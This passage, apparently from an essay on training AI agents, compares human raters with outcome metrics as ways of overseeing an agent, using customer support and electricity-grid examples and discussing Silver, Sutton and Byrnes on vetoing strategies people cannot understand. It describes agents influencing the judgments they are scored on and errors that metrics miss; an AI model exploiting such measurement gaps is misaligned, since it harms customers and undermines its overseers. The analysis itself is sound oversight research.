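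The designer is clearly better off than the rater when people can state the result they want, the agent can't change how they measure it, and the result arrives before much harm is done. Formal mathematics comes closest to meeting these conditions. A stronger model can't get a false proof past a sound proof checker by being persuasive. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but that is usually far easier than following the proof.

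The gap is about the same when the outcome is a judgment that the agent can influence. If the metric counts customers who say their problem is solved, a customer who asked about customs duty on a laptop has to judge whether the answer was right, and may know less about it than a rater would. Waiting helps if a customs bill reveals the mistake within the measurement period. If the mistake costs the customer money without their noticing, the metric misses the same error that a rater would miss.

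In other cases the rater and the designer have different gaps, so each can catch what the other misses. A rater who has the refund rules will reject a false promise even if the designer gave false promises little thought. The designer's cancellation figures may show that a blunt answer works well even though raters dislike it. A company therefore has reason to use both.

Silver and Sutton object to the raters' veto on unfamiliar strategies, but the veto also provides protection that outcome metrics lack. Byrnes points out that other researchers at Google DeepMind, where Silver worked, want to prevent strategies that people can't understand, and have developed a training method to avoid them. The veto blocks good strategies as well as bad ones. A company may be willing to remove it for a customer support agent, because the company can correct mistakes afterwards by refunding the customer and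 retraining the agent. But if an agent controls the safety limits on an electricity grid, the first measured outcome could be a blackout, so someone has to judge each change before it takes effect, even if they understand the grid less well than the agent does.
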